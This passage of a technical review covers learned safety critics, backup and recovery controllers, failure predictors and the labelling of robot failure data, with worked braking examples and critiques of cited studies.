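Tabbara and colleagues studied a much larger change, in which a safety critic moves from one robot design to another. They simulated five two-armed robots on five tasks, such as stacking blocks, and put a box in each robot's path. The planner that controls the robots does not account for the box. The critic estimates how close the robot will come to the box even if it acts as safely as possible from then on. If the estimate is negative, a learned safe policy replaces the planner's command.

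The robot's design matters because the same gripper movement can swing one robot's elbow into the box and another's past it. The table gives the share of runs with a collision.

| Safety critic | Robots in its training data | Other robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Trained on one robot | 37.6% | 54.4% |
| Trained on four robots | 39.8% | 49.8% |

Critics trained on one robot lost almost two thirds of their benefit on unfamiliar robots. They also intervened less, in 5.6% of steps compared with 11.2% on the robot they were trained on. Fewer interventions and more collisions suggest that the critics more often predicted that unsafe commands were safe.

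Training on four robots helped on average, but not in every case. On the Piper robot, the collision rate rose from 51.6% without a filter to 56.0% with a critic trained on the other four. When Piper was in the training data, the rate was 29.3%. On the UR5-WSG robot, the collision rate was lower with the critic trained without it (48.4%) than with the critics trained on it (56.9%), so chance differences between training runs probably affect these figures too.

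Units of the same model are far more alike than these five robots, so a safety critic should lose less performance when it moves between them. The loss may still not be negligible, since a controller's success rate dropped from 98% to 18% on the second Franka arm. That result is for a controller, though, and neither study moved a safety critic between two physical units of the same model.

### Keeping the device intact

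Engineers who provoke failures on a real machine have to limit the damage, and most ways of doing so alter the failure or end it early.

Limits on force and speed are the simplest protection. If an arm stops as soon as the contact force reaches 20 newtons, the log records that the arm hit the glass but not whether the glass would have broken. Slowing the arm near obstacles changes the movement itself, which causes the same problem as slowing the tray.

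An automatic reset, such as a tilting table that rolls a ball back to its starting place, lets the machine run without an operator. However, each run then tends to start from a similar position, which makes the data less varied. The reset can also erase the late consequences of a run, so recording should continue until the reset begins.

A human operator can stop a run that looks dangerous. But operators differ in how early they react, and after a stop nobody knows whether the controller would have recovered. Stopped runs therefore need their own label, separate from "safe" and "unsafe".

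Backup controllers and recovery policies keep a run going by replacing the original controller's commands with their own. This allows much longer experiments but shows less of what the original controller would have done.

### A backup controller on a walking robot

In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) let a controller learn by trial and error on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. A backup controller based on the robot's equations of motion takes over before the robot reaches a safety limit, set at 12 cm from the target body height and 0.6 m/s from the target forward speed.

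Sensing, computing and moving the motors all take time, so the backup takes over at an inner boundary, which is the safety limit multiplied by a factor below one. The paper gives two values of this factor for this robot. With one of them, 0.6, the backup takes over at a deviation of 7.2 cm or 0.36 m/s. It steers the robot back inside the inner boundary and then returns control.

Mao and colleagues prove that the backup keeps the robot within its limits if the error in the backup's equations stays below a fixed bound. The error may exceed that bound on rough or icy ground, so another part of the software estimates the error during the run and compensates when necessary. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of both the bound and the estimate.

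They compared their method with a controller trained in simulation with varied delay and friction to prepare it for the real robot. On the robot, only the controller trained with their method stayed within the safety limits. After 20 practice runs of 15 seconds each, they switched the backup off, and the robot still walked safely.

The evidence is limited to plots and videos, with no count of failed runs. The target speed was also lowered from 0.6 m/s in the simulator to 0.35 m/s on the robot, which was meant to show the new method's strengths. The simulator-trained controller may have failed partly because the speed was unfamiliar, so the result doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap alone.

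If the backup works, the log contains takeovers instead of failures. A takeover shows that the controller crossed the inner boundary, but not that the robot would have fallen. Engineers who need data on falls must either switch the backup off in some runs, perhaps with the robot on a padded floor, or continue the run in a simulator from the recorded state, which reintroduces the simulator's errors.

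### A recovery policy on a robot arm

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned safeguard, which needs no equations of motion. The paper's method, FARL, is for controllers that learned from demonstrations and then improve by trial and error on the real robot. FARL is designed to prevent failures that a person has to put right, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach.

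At each step, a world model predicts what the next $H$ steps would bring under the current controller. The safety critic adds up the predicted probability of failure at each step:

$$C_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, P(\text{failure at step } i),$$

where $\gamma$ is at most 1 and can give later steps less weight. If $C_H$ exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy, trained on examples of escaping from near-failures, issues the command instead.

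Li and colleagues first tested FARL on FailureBench, four simulated tasks they built to test it. The robot has to push a puck without losing it over the edge, shoot a ball into a goal without sending it out of bounds, and push one fragile object past a wall and another past a vase. To train the world model, they added noise to the controller's own commands and recorded the failures.

Over a million steps of further training, FARL had 43.6% fewer runs with a failure than the same learning method without the safeguard. Replacing the world model with a simpler critic that estimates the risk directly raised failures by between 14% and 92%, depending on the task. Even with the full method, between 879 and 3,393 runs per task contained a failure, which is manageable in a simulator but too many for most real robots.

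The physical tests were much shorter, with 50 training runs on each of three similar tasks, using a Franka Panda arm. Li and colleagues report 73.1% fewer failures than without the safeguard. Their chart counts failing steps, so a failure that lasts several steps can count more than once.

They also report an 11.3% improvement in performance, which matches FARL's average gain over its own starting scores. By the same calculation, the method without the safeguard gained 15.0%, though from lower starting scores. FARL finished ahead in two of the three tasks and slightly behind in the third. These results suggest that the safeguard did little harm to learning, but they don't show that it sped learning up.

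The failures used to train the world model for the real arm were not the controller's own, either. A person steered the arm by remote control into failures the controller seemed likely to reach. This takes only 10 to 20 minutes per task, but it covers only the failures people expect, as a list of hazards does. The world model also stays fixed while the controller trains on the arm, so it doesn't learn from failures it misses.

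When the recovery policy takes over, a false alarm looks the same as a rescue, because nobody learns what the original command would have done. Engineers can estimate the share of false alarms by ignoring a random sample of alarms in tasks where a failure does little harm, such as pushing an unbreakable block.

### Failures in service logs

Test drives of self-driving cars were an early source of such records. A disengagement is the moment when the car's software gives up control or the driver takes it back. In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict disengagements from up to ten seconds of the preceding sensor data. They treated the car as a black box.

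The group at the Technical University of Munich followed this with *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2022), which uses 14 hours of autonomous driving recorded by BMW. One model uses camera images to detect difficult situations, such as crowded intersections, several seconds ahead. Another uses data such as speed and steering to detect sudden changes just before a failure. The system averages the models' probabilities. Seven seconds before a disengagement, its accuracy was above 85%, with false alarms in 20% of the sequences that ended normally.

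That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in ordinary driving. If one sequence in 100 ended in a disengagement and the system detected 85% of those disengagements, then 10,000 sequences would produce 85 correct warnings and 1,980 false ones. Only about one warning in 24 would be correct.

TUM's press release, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, reports about 2,500 takeovers. That is one every 20 seconds over 14 hours, so the recordings were presumably selected around takeovers and do not reflect how often they happen on the road. TUM also notes that the system can only recognise kinds of situation it has encountered before. But because the data is stored centrally, one car's takeover can help warn the drivers of all the others.

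Takeovers are an imperfect record of danger. A nervous driver may take over when the car would have coped, which adds a false unsafe example to the log. If the car makes a dangerous mistake that the driver doesn't notice and no harm follows, the log records a success. A model trained on takeovers therefore learns to predict when the driver or the car will end autonomous driving.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pools failures from up to 96 robots to improve the controller they share. Operators reset the scene after each run and record only whether it succeeded. After a failed run, the software takes up to three seconds of data from shortly before the end. It then searches the whole fleet's successful runs for stretches with similar camera images and joint positions, and trains the controller on those stretches more often. The controller never imitates the commands from failed runs.

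On a phone-packing task, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. The tests used 120 runs on two robots that had contributed no training data, so failures fell from 25 to 2. This is encouraging after the poor result on the second Franka arm. The controller in that experiment was trained on data from one arm, while the fleet's controller was trained on data from many robots, which probably covered much of the variation between units. This is a plausible explanation for the better result, but it is untested, and the two studies also used different robots and tasks.

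A fleet records rare events faster than a single device does. Hardware or software faults interrupted one of the 96 robots every 22 minutes on average, or each robot about once every 35 hours. At that rate, a single test unit would need about five months of continuous operation to record 100 faults.

Pooled logs can also mix failures from different versions of the controller, since a fleet rarely updates all at once. Each record should include the controller version, the machine's configuration, and whether the run ended by itself or because a person or a safeguard stopped it.

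## Turning observed runs into labelled safety examples

A log contains sensor readings, commands, and perhaps a note that the run failed. But a model that warns of failures must learn from the moments before anything goes wrong, so engineers need a label for every moment of a run. They usually compute these labels from a safety margin.

### From a failure condition to a safety margin

As an example, a vehicle on a straight track can brake but not steer. It drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and starts braking 11 m away. The failure is contact with the wall, so the margin $h$ can be the vehicle's distance from the wall in metres. At a constant deceleration $a$, a vehicle travelling at speed $v$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$, so its smallest margin is 11 m minus that distance.

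| | Deceleration | Distance needed | Speed at the wall | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 5 m/s² | 10 m | stops before it | +1.0 m |
| Same-type device | 4.5 m/s² | 11.11 m | 1 m/s | −0.11 m |
| Plant | 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 3.5 m/s | −1.5 m |

The simulated vehicle stops in time but the plant crashes, so the simulator's label is a false safe. The same-type device only just touches the wall, so its label has the right sign but greatly understates the severity of the plant's failure. If the device had braked slightly harder than 4.55 m/s², it would have stopped in time too, and its label would also have been a false safe.

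The negative margins in the table don't appear in any log. The wall stops the vehicle, so the recorded gap ends at zero after a light touch and after a serious crash alike. Engineers can recover the missing part from the impact speed, by working out how much farther the vehicle would have travelled before stopping. For the plant,

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = 10^2 - 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 11 = 12, \qquad h = -\frac{12}{2 \cdot 4} = -1.5 \text{ m}.$$

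This formula must use the plant's own deceleration, which can be calculated from the log: the vehicle slowed from 10 to 3.5 m/s over 11 m. Using the simulator's 5 m/s² would give a margin of −1.2 m.

Many margins discard information about how severe a failure was. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict when a humanoid robot would lose its balance or collide with a ball. For the ball task, their margin is the worst of three values, which measure contact, distance and balance. The contact value is the same for any hit, so a graze counts as much as a hard blow.

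Taking the worst value only makes sense if the parts share a scale. Suppose the vehicle is 2 m from the wall and its brakes are 40 degrees below their temperature limit. The gap is the smaller number, but metres and degrees aren't comparable. Engineers could instead divide each value by the smallest reserve they would accept. If those reserves are 1 m and 50 degrees, the gap scores 2.0 and the brakes score 0.8, so the brakes are closer to failing.

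Some failures can't be defined by a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag as a robot arm lifts it. For this task, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a classifier trained on safe and failed observations to score safe ones above a chosen positive number and failures below the negative of that number. As with any other margin, a positive score means safe and a negative score means failure. But the size of the score is not a distance, so engineers can't compare it with a simulator error of, say, 5 mm.

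Conventions also differ between research groups. Chen and colleagues use positive numbers for danger, the reverse of the usage here. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) counts a margin of exactly zero as unsafe, whereas Ahmed and Begum let a command through at zero. Anyone who pools such data has to convert it to one convention first.

### Three labels for the moments before a failure

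An **outcome label** gives every moment the result of the whole run. It is simple and often the best label available, but it can mislabel individual moments. Suppose the vehicle clips a traffic cone and then stops correctly before the wall. If the recorded outcome is "stopped before the wall", the moments just before the cone count as safe. If it is "hit something", all the moments after the cone count as unsafe.

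A **horizon label** marks a moment as unsafe if the run fails within the next $H$ steps. With a horizon of one second, only the plant's last 5.5 m before the wall are labelled unsafe. But at 10 m/s the plant needs 12.5 m to stop, so between 12.5 m and 5.5 m from the wall it is labelled safe even though the crash is already unavoidable. A horizon of 1.8 seconds would cover this stretch, while a much longer one would also mark moments when the plant had plenty of time to brake. The best value depends on speed and brakes, so a single $H$ rarely suits a whole dataset.

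A **hindsight label** is the smallest margin from the present moment to the end of the run:

$$y_t = \min_{k \geq t} h(s_k, a_k),$$

where $s_k$ and $a_k$ are the state and the command at step $k$. The sign shows whether a failure still lies ahead, and the size shows how narrow the escape was or how bad the failure. Splitting off the first term gives a recursion:

$$y_t = \min\Big(h_t,\ \min_{k \geq t+1} h_k\Big) = \min(h_t,\ y_{t+1}).$$

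One backward pass through the log is therefore enough, starting from $y_T = h_T$ at the last step $T$. Suppose the simulated vehicle stops 1 m from the wall and then reverses, with gaps of 30, 11, 1, 4 and 8 m at five moments. The last label is 8, and each earlier label is the smaller of the gap at that moment and the label that follows it. The labels are therefore 1, 1, 1, 4 and 8, rising once the vehicle backs away from the wall.

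Outcome and hindsight labels can differ a great deal in practice. Ahmed and Begum combine the two by giving the last step of a run +1 for success or −1 for failure, which makes every moment of a failed run unsafe. In one of their datasets, 118 of 270 runs failed, and 18,844 of 26,977 moments are unsafe. The tasks take 80 to 120 steps, so failed runs account for at most 14,160 of the unsafe moments. At least 4,600 must come from successful runs, presumably because the margin fell below zero partway through.

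### What discounting changes

The backward pass needs a finished run. Many learning methods update after every step and replace $y_{t+1}$ with the model's own prediction $V$ for the next state. The rule becomes $V(s_t) = \min(h_t, V(s_{t+1}))$, which doesn't always have a single solution. If the vehicle stays 1 m from the wall permanently, the next state is the same as the current one and the rule reduces to $V = \min(1, V)$. The correct value, 1, satisfies this, but so does every lower number, so training may never correct a wrong prediction such as −5.

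Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by adding a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts:

$$V(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\,h_t + \gamma \min(h_t,\ V(s_{t+1})).$$

Now 1 is the only solution for the parked vehicle, and each full round of updates multiplies the largest remaining error by $\gamma$ or less.

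Discounting can make the label wrong by mixing in the present margin. In the plant's run from 30 m out, with ten steps a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, the undiscounted label is −1.5 m throughout, but the discounted label starts at +3.3 m and turns negative only about 14 m from the wall. The discount alone therefore produces false safe labels for the first 15 m of a run that ends in a crash. A $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces the error. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) makes the same criticism of some earlier discounted methods and proposes a version that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe.

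Ahmed and Begum use a different discount, $y_t = \min(h_t, \gamma\, y_{t+1})$, which shrinks the future margin but never changes its sign. In the same run, −1.5 m at the wall becomes about −1.0 m at the start. They want the margin to shrink because otherwise every moment before the worst point gets the same label, whether the crash is three seconds away or a tenth of a second. But with $\gamma = 0.95$, a failure 100 steps ahead contributes less than 1% of its margin, so a small prediction error can flip the sign. On their task, though, 0.95 and 0.99 worked almost equally well.

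Sue and colleagues describe a similar problem in methods that add up discounted rewards over a run. Discounting makes a fixed penalty for failure count for less the later the failure comes, which blurs the boundary between safe states and states that lead to failure. They offset this by increasing the penalty over the run at the same rate as the discount reduces it.

A model trained on complete runs doesn't have to learn from predictions, and Chen and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained one model on hindsight labels from full runs and another on discounted one-step labels. They trained a third on a compromise, which takes the worst margin over a random number of steps and sometimes includes the model's prediction for later steps. The table gives the share of unsafe moments that each model classified as safe.

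| Labels | Flat ground, simulated | Rough ground, simulated | Ball, simulated | Flat ground, real | Ball, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 19.9% | 23.2% |
| Random number of steps | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| One step | 49.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% | 72.2% |

The one-step model missed about half or more of the unsafe moments in every test. Short training may explain part of this, because one-step labels pass information about a failure back only one step per update, and training lasted 2,000 steps. The test labels also came from full runs, which favours the first row. Even so, full-run labels are the natural choice when the runs are already complete, as in most simulated data.

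### This controller or any controller

A second controller drives the same vehicle in the simulator and starts braking 9 m from the wall. The vehicle needs 10 m to stop, so its smallest margin is −1.0 m, and the hindsight label for the state 30 m from the wall is also −1.0 m. But the crash was still avoidable at 30 m, since a controller that braked at once would have stopped with 20 m to spare.

The label is correct for the controller that produced the run. Whether any controller could have avoided the failure is a separate matter, and it has its own margin:

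$$V^*(s) = \min\Big(h(s),\ \max_a V^*(f(s,a))\Big),$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows command $a$. The maximum means that from each state on, the vehicle receives the best possible command. Tabbara and colleagues train their safety critics to estimate this value. For the vehicle it is simply the gap minus the distance needed to stop.

| Gap, at 10 m/s | Controller that brakes at 9 m, simulator | Best controller, simulator | Best controller, plant |
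|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | −1.0 m | +20.0 m | +17.5 m |
| 12 m | −1.0 m | +2.0 m | −0.5 m |
| 9.5 m | −1.0 m | −0.5 m | −3.0 m |

Sue and colleagues call states like the one at 9.5 m irrecoverable. The vehicle hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent a crash. Their example is a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from a kerb. At 12 m, the simulator wrongly labels the state safe even for the best controller, because the plant's brakes are weaker than the simulator's and a crash is already inevitable.

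A successful run proves that at least one controller could avoid failure from the states in that run, under those conditions. A failed run doesn't prove that its states were irrecoverable, because another controller might have avoided the failure. To find irrecoverable states, engineers have to either try other commands from the same state, which is easy in a simulator that can restart from a saved moment, or train a second controller solely for safety. Sue and colleagues trained a second controller and checked the method on a simulated object moving along a line, for which the exact boundary of the safe region is known. The region their model classified as safe lay entirely inside the true one. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because the state consists of only a position and a speed.

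The right label depends on how it will be used. A monitor that predicts whether this controller will fail needs labels based on what this controller does, but a filter that hands over to a backup needs labels based on what the backup can do. Labels based on the best possible controller could mark a situation as safe because that controller can stop in time, even though the backup can't.

Retraining a controller can also invalidate its labels. If engineers retrain the second controller so that it brakes at 11 m, its simulated label at 30 m changes from −1.0 to +1.0 m, even though the vehicle and track are the same. Labels for the best controller remain valid after this retraining.

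### Runs that end early

A run is censored when the recording stops before the result is clear. Suppose a time limit ends a run while the vehicle is 15 m from the wall and still moving at 10 m/s. The smallest recorded margin is +15 m, but the vehicle could still crash. Later moments can lower the minimum but cannot raise it, so any error from stopping too soon makes the hindsight label too optimistic.

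How engineers label a run that was cut off depends on its state at the cut-off. If the margin was already negative, the earlier moments are still labelled unsafe. If the vehicle had stopped with its brakes on, the run is complete. In other cases, engineers can let the run continue, or store the label as "at most 15 m" and keep it out of the safe examples. They can also use a horizon label, which is known for every moment at least $H$ steps before the cut-off.

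Chen and colleagues assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of a run would stay safe. The assumption is plausible for a robot that has regained its balance after a push, but they acknowledge that it can fail and bias the labels.

When a safety driver intervenes, the moments before the takeover have no known label for the controller. Suppose the driver takes over at 15 m, brakes at once and stops the vehicle with 2.5 m to spare. Without the takeover, the controller would have crashed if it had braked at 11 m, but would have stopped with 0.5 m left if it had braked at 13 m. The driver's stop does show that the situation was still recoverable, so the moments before the takeover can serve as safe examples for the best controller. If engineers continue the run in a simulator without the driver, they should mark the result as a simulated label.

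### Repeated runs and neighbouring moments

The same starting state can lead to different outcomes when sensor noise or the road surface varies. Suppose the vehicle stops with a margin of +1.0 m in nine runs and crashes with −1.5 m in the tenth. The average margin is +0.75 m, which looks safe even though 10% of runs fail. Ahmed and Begum, like Chen and colleagues, train their models to minimise squared error, and the average is the prediction that minimises it. Engineers can preserve the failure by storing the share of failed runs with the state, or by training on the worst or near-worst margin. If the outcome depends on something measurable, such as tyre pressure, recording it may explain the difference.

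Moments from the same run add much less information than the same number of moments from separate runs, because they show nearly the same scene and often share a label. Ahmed and Begum's 26,977 moments come from 270 runs. For learning what leads to failure, their dataset is closer in value to 118 failures than to 18,844 unsafe examples. Longer runs contribute more moments, so engineers may want to give each run equal weight.

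Engineers must split training and test data by run. If they instead assign 80% of all moments to training at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the moments immediately before and after a given test moment is in the training set. The vehicle at 19 m looks almost the same as at 20 m and has the same label, so a model can score well by recognising the run. Its score on a new run could be far lower.

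Related runs should also be kept together in either the training set or the test set, including replays, near-copies from a search for failures, and simulated continuations of a real run. If the model is meant for new devices or tasks, the test set should consist of devices or tasks absent from the training data.

Reported scores don't always make clear whether a network was tested on the runs it was trained on. Ahmed and Begum trained the network that computes their margin on 270 runs, 152 successes and 118 failures, and report 99.3% accuracy on a set with the same counts. If these are the same runs, the figure measures how well the network fits its training data and is weak evidence of its accuracy on new runs.

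### Labels from people and from vision-language models

When no sensor measures the failure, a person or a program has to identify it from the recording. A person can mark the moment of an impact or a spill fairly precisely, but can't see from the video that failure was already unavoidable when the plant was at 12.5 m. It is better to have people label the visible failures and to compute the earlier labels from those.

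People also disagree about borderline cases, and overall agreement can hide this. Two people who each mark 5% of clips as unsafe can agree on 95% of all clips but on only a third of the clips that either one marks as unsafe, so agreement on the unsafe clips is the figure to check.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are a cheaper substitute. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate robot runs from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The runs were videos generated by a learned simulator. Some of the middle scores are for runs in which the simulator failed, for example because an object vanished, so that these failures aren't counted against the controller.

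GPT-4o's average scores for eight controllers closely matched a ranking from real robots, with a correlation of 0.989. But on about 100 runs that humans also scored, GPT-4o's scores were about one point higher on average. It sometimes gave a 4 or 5 to a run in which the scene had hardly changed.

These results are compatible because adding a point to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but give many individual runs the wrong label. A high correlation between controllers is therefore weak evidence that individual runs are labelled correctly. Scores that are too high are the dangerous kind of error in safety data because they can cause unsafe runs to be labelled safe.

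Their scoring procedure is also better suited to measuring progress than safety. GPT-4o received one frame per second, so a contact that lasts 0.2 seconds has only a 20% chance of appearing in a frame. It scored the two halves of a run separately, skipping the second if the first was a success, and the higher score counted. A robot that placed a glass correctly and then knocked it over could keep the full score. For safety labels, the lower score should count, and the judge needs frames from around every contact.

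The choice of camera also mattered. GPT-4o was supposed to judge progress from two fixed cameras and use the wrist camera only to detect simulator errors. When it could also use the wrist camera to judge progress, the rank correlation with the real results fell from 0.970 to 0.862.

Another approach is to create the failures, so that the cause is known from the start. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, built a program called FailGen that alters successful simulated demonstrations in one of seven ways:

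- the gripper doesn't close
- the grip loosens on the way
- the gripper goes to the wrong position
- the gripper turns to the wrong angle
- a necessary rotation is missing
- the steps happen in the wrong order
- the robot handles the wrong object

Duan and colleagues trained a vision-language model, AHA, to detect and explain failures, using about 49,000 image-and-text pairs from 79 simulated tasks. The simulator's success check identified which changes made a task fail. Templates then turned each of those changes into a question and an answer stating, for example, that the sub-task failed because the gripper rotated to the wrong angle.

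The explanations are more reliable than a person's guess because the program caused the failures. But they cover only those seven types of failure, and the controller didn't make the mistakes itself. Duan and colleagues suggest sampling failures from trained controllers as a next step.

The larger version of AHA was tested on tasks that were not in its training data. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers on whether a sub-task had succeeded.

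| Model | New simulated tasks | Another simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA-13B | 70.2% | 100% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 61.1% | 97.1% | 57.1% |
| AHA's base model, before this training | 8.0% | 2.2% | 0% |

The scores in the bottom row are suspiciously low, since random guessing between yes and no would score about 50%. Either the base model rarely gave a usable answer, or it nearly always answered "yes" and the test sets contained almost only failures. In the second case, a model that always answered "no" would score close to 100%, and AHA's errors on the real robot would mostly be failures that it labelled as successes. Newer models may well do better than either AHA or GPT-4o, but engineers would still have to check them against human labels, separately for failures and successes.

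### What to record

FailGen stores the failure type, its parameters and the affected step in a configuration file. Ahmed and Begum log the state, command, safety scores and outcome at every step. A complete record needs more information than either includes, and the table shows an example for the simulated braking run.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Run and parent run | Run 412, restarted from run 398 | Keeps related runs together when splitting the data |
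| Controller | Version 3, with its input processing | Shows which labels expire after retraining |
| Simulator or device | Simulator 2.1, deceleration 5 m/s²; for a device, its serial number, firmware, calibration and load | Identifies runs to relabel when a setting proves wrong |
| Starting conditions | Seed, speed, and how the conditions were drawn | Allows a replay and a correct failure rate |
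| Time series | Gap, speed, camera images and brake command, with times | Allows new margins and labels |
| End of the run | Stopped, contact at a given speed, time limit or takeover | Identifies censored runs and recovers negative margins |
| Label | +1.0 m, hindsight, no discount | Prevents a mix of incompatible labels |
| Source of the label | Computed from the gap, or a named person, or a model with its version and prompt | Allows a correction if the source proves unreliable |

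The parent run matters even when two runs look different. Jeon and colleagues, for instance, made new test scenes by changing the background of existing ones while keeping the robot's starting state and instruction the same.

The settings and time series are more useful than the label, because engineers can recompute the label from them. Once they measure the plant's deceleration at 4 m/s², they can correct the simulated braking run's label from +1.0 to −1.5 m without a new run. This works because the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can. A controller that adjusts its commands to what it senses would have behaved differently with weaker brakes, so engineers would have to rerun it from the stored seed with the corrected setting.

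## Training on the labelled examples

Engineers can use one set of labelled runs to train a failure predictor, a safety critic or the controller itself. Each needs its own **loss**, the number that training is meant to reduce.

### Failure predictors

A failure predictor reads recent observations and outputs the probability $p$ that the run will fail. Let $y_i$ be 1 if example $i$ led to a failure and 0 if it did not. The usual loss is a weighted cross-entropy:

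$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,w\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

With $w = 1$, a failure that the model gave a 1% probability adds 4.6 to the sum, while one it gave 90% adds 0.1. A larger $w$ makes rare failures count for more, and so does duplicating them in the training data.

Either change also shifts the output. Suppose 7% of the examples are failures and engineers copy the failures until they make up half of the data. An output of 50% then corresponds to a true probability of 7%, and an output of 90% to about 40%. Engineers can convert the outputs back if they know the original share of failures.

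At run time, the predictor updates $p$ at every step and raises an alarm when $p$ crosses a threshold. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such an alarm on a robot that repeatedly fits a wrench onto a nut and turns it. The wrench's opening is only 1 to 2 mm wider than the nut, and the nut may rotate when the wrench touches it. If the predictor raises an alarm, the robot lifts the wrench and tries again.

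They ran the finished controller for 10,000 simulated episodes and built three predictors from the records. The first is a timer. It looks up how many of the simulated runs still succeeded from this point on, and triggers a retry when the share falls below 20%. The "moving-window" model uses the recent positions of wrench and nut to estimate when success will come. It treats failed runs as censored, as though success would have come after the time limit, and outputs the two parameters $\lambda$ and $\rho$ of a Weibull distribution:

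$$S(\tau) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\rho}\right).$$

Here $S(\tau)$ is the probability that success comes later than step $\tau$, so the chance of success within the next 30 steps is $S(t) - S(t+30)$. In simulation, the robot retried when this chance fell below 13%. The last model is a plain classifier that predicts whether the whole run will succeed. It was trained on data in which failures were copied until there were as many failures as successes.

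The real arm made 50 attempts with each nut size and method. Liu and colleagues left out the moving-window model because the real controller runs at a different frequency.

| Method | Large nut | Medium nut | Small nut | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 94% | 92% | 92% | 29–31 |
| Timer | 100% | 96% | 94% | 38–48 |
| Classifier | 100% | 100% | 96% | 31–36 |

In total, the robot succeeded in 139 of 150 attempts without retries, 145 with the timer and 148 with the classifier. Most of the gain therefore came from retrying itself, and the classifier's three extra successes over the timer could be due to chance. The classifier more clearly improved speed, because the robot retried earlier and less often with it.

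Small gains in success rate matter in a repeated task. Liu and colleagues point out that if each insertion succeeds with probability $P$, the expected number of successes before the first failure is $P/(1-P)$, which is 11.5 at 92% and 24 at 96%. Retrying also suits this task because a failed insertion does no damage and a false alarm wastes a few seconds. It would not help after an irreversible failure, such as dropping and breaking a glass.

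A predictor that uses only past observations can't predict whether the next command will make things worse. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a detector of visible failure with a model that predicts the consequences of the proposed command, which makes the monitor more like a safety critic.

### Safety critics and their filters

If the labels are hindsight labels $y_i$, the simplest loss for a critic $Q$ is the squared error:

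$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q(s_i,a_i) - y_i\big)^2.$$

At run time, the filter passes the command on if $Q$ is high enough. Otherwise it hands control to a backup or changes the command.

Nakamura and colleagues use a backup. As the previous section described, they first train a classifier that gives safe observations a positive score and failures a negative one. Its loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}}\max\big(0,\ \delta - \ell(z)\big) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed}}\max\big(0,\ \delta + \ell(z)\big),$$

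where $z$ is a compressed encoding of the camera images, $\ell$ is the score and $\delta$ is a positive number. A safe observation adds nothing to the loss once its score reaches $\delta$, and neither does a failure once its score is down to $-\delta$.

The classifier detects only failures that are already visible, so a critic, $V$, learns from the classifier's scores which states lead to failure even under the best commands. The critic trains on runs generated by a world model, and a second network learns the safest command for each state. During a real run, the filter uses the world model to predict the state that the controller's command would lead to. If $V$ is above a threshold for that state, the filter allows the command. Otherwise, it substitutes the safest command.

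In a simulated driving task simple enough to calculate exactly which states are safe, the image-based critic classified 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of the safe states as unsafe. From 250 starting points where a collision was still avoidable, the learned safe commands avoided it 240 times.

Their next simulated robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one failed run, the classifier reacted at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, while the critic turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The researchers compared their filter with SQRL, an earlier method whose critic estimates the discounted probability of failure. With $c_t = 1$ when a failure occurs and 0 otherwise, its loss is

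$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(Q(z_t,a_t) - \big[c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,Q(z_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]\Big)^2.$$

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's threshold made the robot almost useless at its task. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that their method is less sensitive to such settings, but the comparison includes only one threshold for their own filter. Each row covers just 50 runs, so the drop from 18 accidents to 10 might be partly luck.

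The dataset for the real arm, which had to pick up an open bag of sweets, contained 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random commands, 150 demonstrations without a spill and 150 with one. To get frequent failures, a controller was trained on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. Three of those four spills lost a single sweet. The filter hardly interfered with a good controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

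The filter also worked on bags of the same brand in other colours. It failed on two types of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The encoder may still have recognised a bag of sweets, but the world model had no data on how stiffer bags move.

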